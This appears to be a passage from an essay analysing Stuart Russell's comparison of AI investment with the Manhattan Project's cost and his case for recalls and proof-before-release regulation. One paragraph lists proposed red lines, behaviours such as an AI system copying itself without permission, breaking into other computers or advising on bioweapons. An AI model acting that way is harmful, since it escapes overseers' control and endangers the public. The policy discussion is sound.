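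Russell worded his claim in 2025 dollars, so the most reliable multiple is actual capital expenditure divided by the price-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. That multiple is 20 to 26, about half of his 50. Most of the difference comes from his low figure for the Manhattan Project, and the rest from the four companies spending less than a trillion dollars.

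## From the size of the spending to the case for regulation

Russell uses the spending figures to argue for regulation. Put together from his statements between 2023 and 2026, the argument has four premises:

1. The value of AGI pulls money in, and the pull gets stronger as AGI gets closer.
2. Safety teams have little power inside the companies.
3. No company can slow down alone, because its investors would replace the chief executive.
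4. Governments can't match the companies' spending, so the law has to make companies pay for safety themselves.

He concludes that developers should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Only the fourth premise depends much on how AI spending compares with a government programme, and a multiple of 20 would support it about as well as a multiple of 50.

### The pull of the prize

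Russell, in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, explains where his $14 quadrillion comes from. AGI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which he equates with a tenfold increase in world GDP. The $14 quadrillion is the net present value of that increase, meaning the sum today that would be worth as much as all the future gains. He gives no discount rate, but it is easy to work one out. World output was about $100 trillion a year when he testified, so the gain would be $900 trillion a year:

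$900 trillion ÷ 0.064 = about $14 quadrillion

That implies a discount rate of 6.4% if the full gain starts immediately and lasts forever. If the gain started 20 years later, the same rate would give a present value of about $4 quadrillion.

A bigger problem is that this figure is the value to the whole world. Investors would keep only part of it, since competition would pass much of the gain on to customers. Still, an investor who saw a 10% chance of success, and expected to capture 1% of the value, would value the opportunity at $14 trillion. The premise holds even with numbers much smaller than Russell's, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with the Manhattan Project.

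Russell told The Diary Of A CEO that the pull should get stronger because people invest more as success looks more likely, and because products such as ChatGPT bring in revenue along the way. The pull therefore depends on what investors believe. In his 2024 talk, Russell said language models might be a detour on the way to AGI, so he must think investors can feel the pull while misjudging how far away AGI is. That is quite possible, but then the pull could weaken quickly if they changed their minds.

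The economy's dependence on the build-out is a separate reason why stopping is hard. In *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) quotes a news report of the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh's projection that investment in data centres and related infrastructure would total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Halting the AI build-out might well cause one. The ratio of GDP shares, about nine to one, is a better guide to this dependence than any multiple in dollars.

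### Safety teams and safety budgets

Russell told Bartlett that each company has a safety division, but that it can't really forbid the other divisions to release a system. He thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind took safety more seriously than the other companies. They then discussed Jan Leike, who left OpenAI saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who also left. In his 2024 talk, Russell cited a letter from former OpenAI staff that described a "reckless race for dominance".

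All of this evidence concerns one company, and most of it dates from 2024. Outsiders can't easily tell how often safety teams at other companies have delayed or changed a release. The premise is plausible but has little evidence behind it, and the size of the spending isn't evidence either way.

Figures for safety spending are poor, because companies seldom separate it from other research. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, but that figure is too old to be much use now. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), a paper in *Science* that Russell co-signed, estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. If the five frontier developers divided their money the same way, safety would get $1 billion to $3 billion of the roughly $110 billion they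 are spending on research and training in 2026. This is little better than a guess, since companies don't publish research in proportion to what it costs.

The *Science* paper called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The year before, Bengio had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that safety should get at least as much as the world invests in making AI more capable, which would be at least half of the total.

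A third of $110 billion is about $37 billion, slightly more than the Manhattan Project cost in 2025 dollars, and the companies would have to spend it every year. OpenAI's share for 2025 would have been $6.4 billion. Applying the same fraction to Russell's trillion dollars gives more than $330 billion, which makes little sense when most of the trillion pays for buildings and chips. Money alone wouldn't resolve Russell's complaint, because a team with a third of the budget could still lack the power to stop a release.

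### Why no company stops alone

Russell told the AFP news agency in February 2026 that he believes the chief executive of every leading AI company "wants to disarm". According to Bove, Russell added that none could do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out. He had told Bartlett much the same, and described a chief executive who regarded a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case, because governments would then regulate AI.

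Much of this rests on private conversations, and Russell said he had not had this one with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Executives also have an obvious motive for saying their investors leave them no choice. Tooze (2026) writes in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic translation of his *Financial Times* column, that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for rules on the pace of development, people suspected them of spreading alarm to get regulation that would protect a fragile monopoly.

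The claim about dismissal isn't true of every company. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so investors couldn't remove him. But Russell also says that people will move their money elsewhere if a company seems to be falling behind, and that threat doesn't depend on anyone being dismissed. It is much greater for OpenAI and Anthropic, which need outside capital, than for Google or Meta, which have large profits from advertising. Anthropic would also struggle to meet its $895 billion of spending commitments if its growth stopped. The pressure on a company therefore depends on how large its commitments are relative to its income, not on how they compare with the cost of the bomb.

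### Recalls in place of public money

In his spoken answer, Russell gave a figure of $10 billion a month for the money that he said no government agency could match. His written testimony gives a lower figure from the investor Ian Hogarth, who counted $20 billion raised by eight organisations in the first three months of 2023. That is less than $7 billion a month, or about two-thirds of the spoken figure.

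The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this premise because it shows a government spending on that scale. Berg and Ho estimate that a programme as large, relative to GDP, as the bomb project in its peak year would cost $122 billion. That would exceed the research and training budgets of all five frontier developers, but fall far short of a trillion dollars. The premise is therefore true of agencies as Congress now funds them, and true if government has to match the whole build-out, but it is false as a claim about what the United States could afford to spend on research.

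Russell's alternative was to redirect the companies' own money. Regulators would force a company to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, for instance by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build biological weapons. The system would stay off the market until the company could show that it would never break the rules again. He reasoned that because a long recall could put a company out of business, companies would either pay for the research needed to understand their systems or redesign them.

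The incentive has grown since 2023. Anthropic's third-quarter expenses of $17.5 billion and operating loss of $567 million imply revenue of about $17 billion, so it would lose more than $5 billion a month in revenue if all its models were recalled. The government would not have to match any company's budget to regulate it.

Amodei supported a recall mechanism at the hearing because a system would sometimes pass its tests and later prove dangerous. Blumenthal was more cautious because, as a state attorney general, he had seen consumers ignore recalls. He wanted enforcement with "teeth". He also warned that agencies often come to serve the industries they regulate, and suggested letting individuals sue as a check. The warning is serious for Russell, who says the companies are spending billions on lobbying, since that money could also weaken a recall law.

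A penalty that can destroy a company also gives it a strong reason to hide violations, which may be why Russell agreed that compulsory reporting had to come first. A recall comes after the harm, which is tolerable for defamation but not for extinction. And a company can't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone has been able to download. To address that, Russell proposes changing the hardware so that chips run only software that carries a proof of its own safety, which he admits would be a "huge lift".

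### Proof before release

That last weakness is the reason for demanding proof in advance. Russell models his approach on the regulation of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, where providers have to show that a product meets set criteria before selling it. If no provider can do that, he wrote, "so be it". He told the senators that nuclear designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard had since risen to once in 10 million years.

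The four premises don't fully support this conclusion. At most they show that companies won't restrain themselves and that governments can't simply outspend them. Someone could accept all four and still prefer liability or outside audits. To justify putting the burden of proof on developers, Russell also needs the premise that the possible harm is very grave. He supports it with other evidence, including company heads' own estimates of the risk of extinction.

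A regulator would also need a definition of "safe". Russell concedes in the written testimony that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. He instead proposes red lines, behaviours so plainly unacceptable that a rule can define them. A system would cross one by copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers, or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cross these lines. Russell says meeting such requirements is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it.

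Companies object that they can't give high-confidence assurances about their systems, and that China will win if the law requires such assurances. Russell replied in 2024 with a story about an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and the breeders get the rules abolished. His point is that the industry chose a technology it can't vouch for, and the public shouldn't have to bear the consequences. The reply is fair on the question of blame, but the problem of competition with China remains unless China adopts the same rule, so Russell has called for international coordination.

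The White House commitments of September 2026 are much weaker. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The arrangement partly addresses Russell's third premise because the companies signed together, and he has long admired outside audits of company accounts. But most of these companies already had safety teams, and Russell's complaint was that such teams lacked power. A voluntary commitment also can't force a product off the market. Russell made a similar criticism in 2023, when an earlier set of White House commitments bound companies only to give "significant attention" to dangerous behaviour.

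### If the spending is a bubble

Russell also concludes from the figures that investors will leave if they don't get an adequate return. The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry*, written after the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, reports his remarks to the *Financial Times*. He said that investors "all run for the exits" and that things can collapse very fast. He recalled the 1980s, when funding dried up because AI systems weren't making money. The argument's hopeful conclusion, that a crash would give the field time to change course, doesn't appear in these remarks.

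The return needed depends on the amount invested, so the cost of the bomb is again irrelevant. Russell's doubts about language models matter much more, but some of them now look outdated. In 2023 he wrote that the models still couldn't reliably add large numbers and had trouble devising complex plans. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The limit was about one hour in March 2025, and the results show no plateau.

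Russell made the more careful claim that adding data and computing power alone would be unlikely to produce AGI, and he may still be right. He had said that progress needed ideas as well as money, and researchers seem to have found some useful ideas. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities.

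Even if models keep improving, AI investment could still be a bubble, because investors can lose money if they paid too much or competition drives prices down. Anthropic's implied annual revenue is nearly $70 billion, which is very high for a young company but less than a tenth of what four hyperscalers are spending on capital projects in 2026. Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026) puts the money already invested in American AI at more than $3.1 trillion, much of it borrowed against unproven revenues.

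A crash would probably slow the building of new data centres for a few years, but it is much less clear that it would slow research or that the surviving developers would use the time to work on safety. The same article suggests that a crisis may be the only way for the industry to prosper. Existing data centres would remain, and the survivors could rent them cheaply. In the 1980s funding fell because AI systems had few valuable uses, whereas today's systems have paying customers.

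### The bomb project as a yardstick

Other people have used the Manhattan Project to argue for the opposite of what Russell wants. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, proposed a Manhattan Project for AI so that the country could race to acquire AGI. It saw the bomb project as proof that a determined state can win a race. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, thinks, like Russell, that nobody can win this one. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called it a "suicide race" and argued that nobody knows how to control such a system, so the winner would gain no power from it. He wanted the government to build specialised AI tools instead.

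Historians and policy writers have criticised the analogy. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks it useful as a warning about leaving huge decisions to single individuals, such as a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons or the head of an AI company. But she points out that a released model, unlike a nuclear launch, does its harm later, through whoever chooses to misuse it. Tooze objects that the first bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, calls equating AI with nuclear attack misleadingly simple. But Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds a strong parallel in motives, since in both cases people kept building something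 they thought might destroy humanity.

None of these objections undermines the cost comparison, since comparing what two projects cost does not imply that they are alike in other ways. Tooze's point about private money even helps Russell, because it explains why this spending is harder to stop than the government's was.

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, which Martin and Halina wrote in about 2019, raises two objections about cost. The first was that no AI project came near the cost of the bomb, which they put at $30 billion in then-current dollars. That is out of date, since OpenAI alone planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026. The second objection still applies. The Manhattan Project began after physicists had worked out the essential science, so its money went into a well-defined engineering problem. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so a dollar spent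 on AGI may buy much less progress than a dollar spent on the bomb. The ratio of AGI spending to the Manhattan Project's cost therefore measures effort and doesn't show how close anyone is to AGI.

The nuclear arms race may convey the scale of the spending better than the Manhattan Project does. Tooze cites the Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, or about $11 trillion in today's money. Projected spending on data centres and related infrastructure from 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion, nearly as much in eight years as the United States spent on nuclear weapons in 57.
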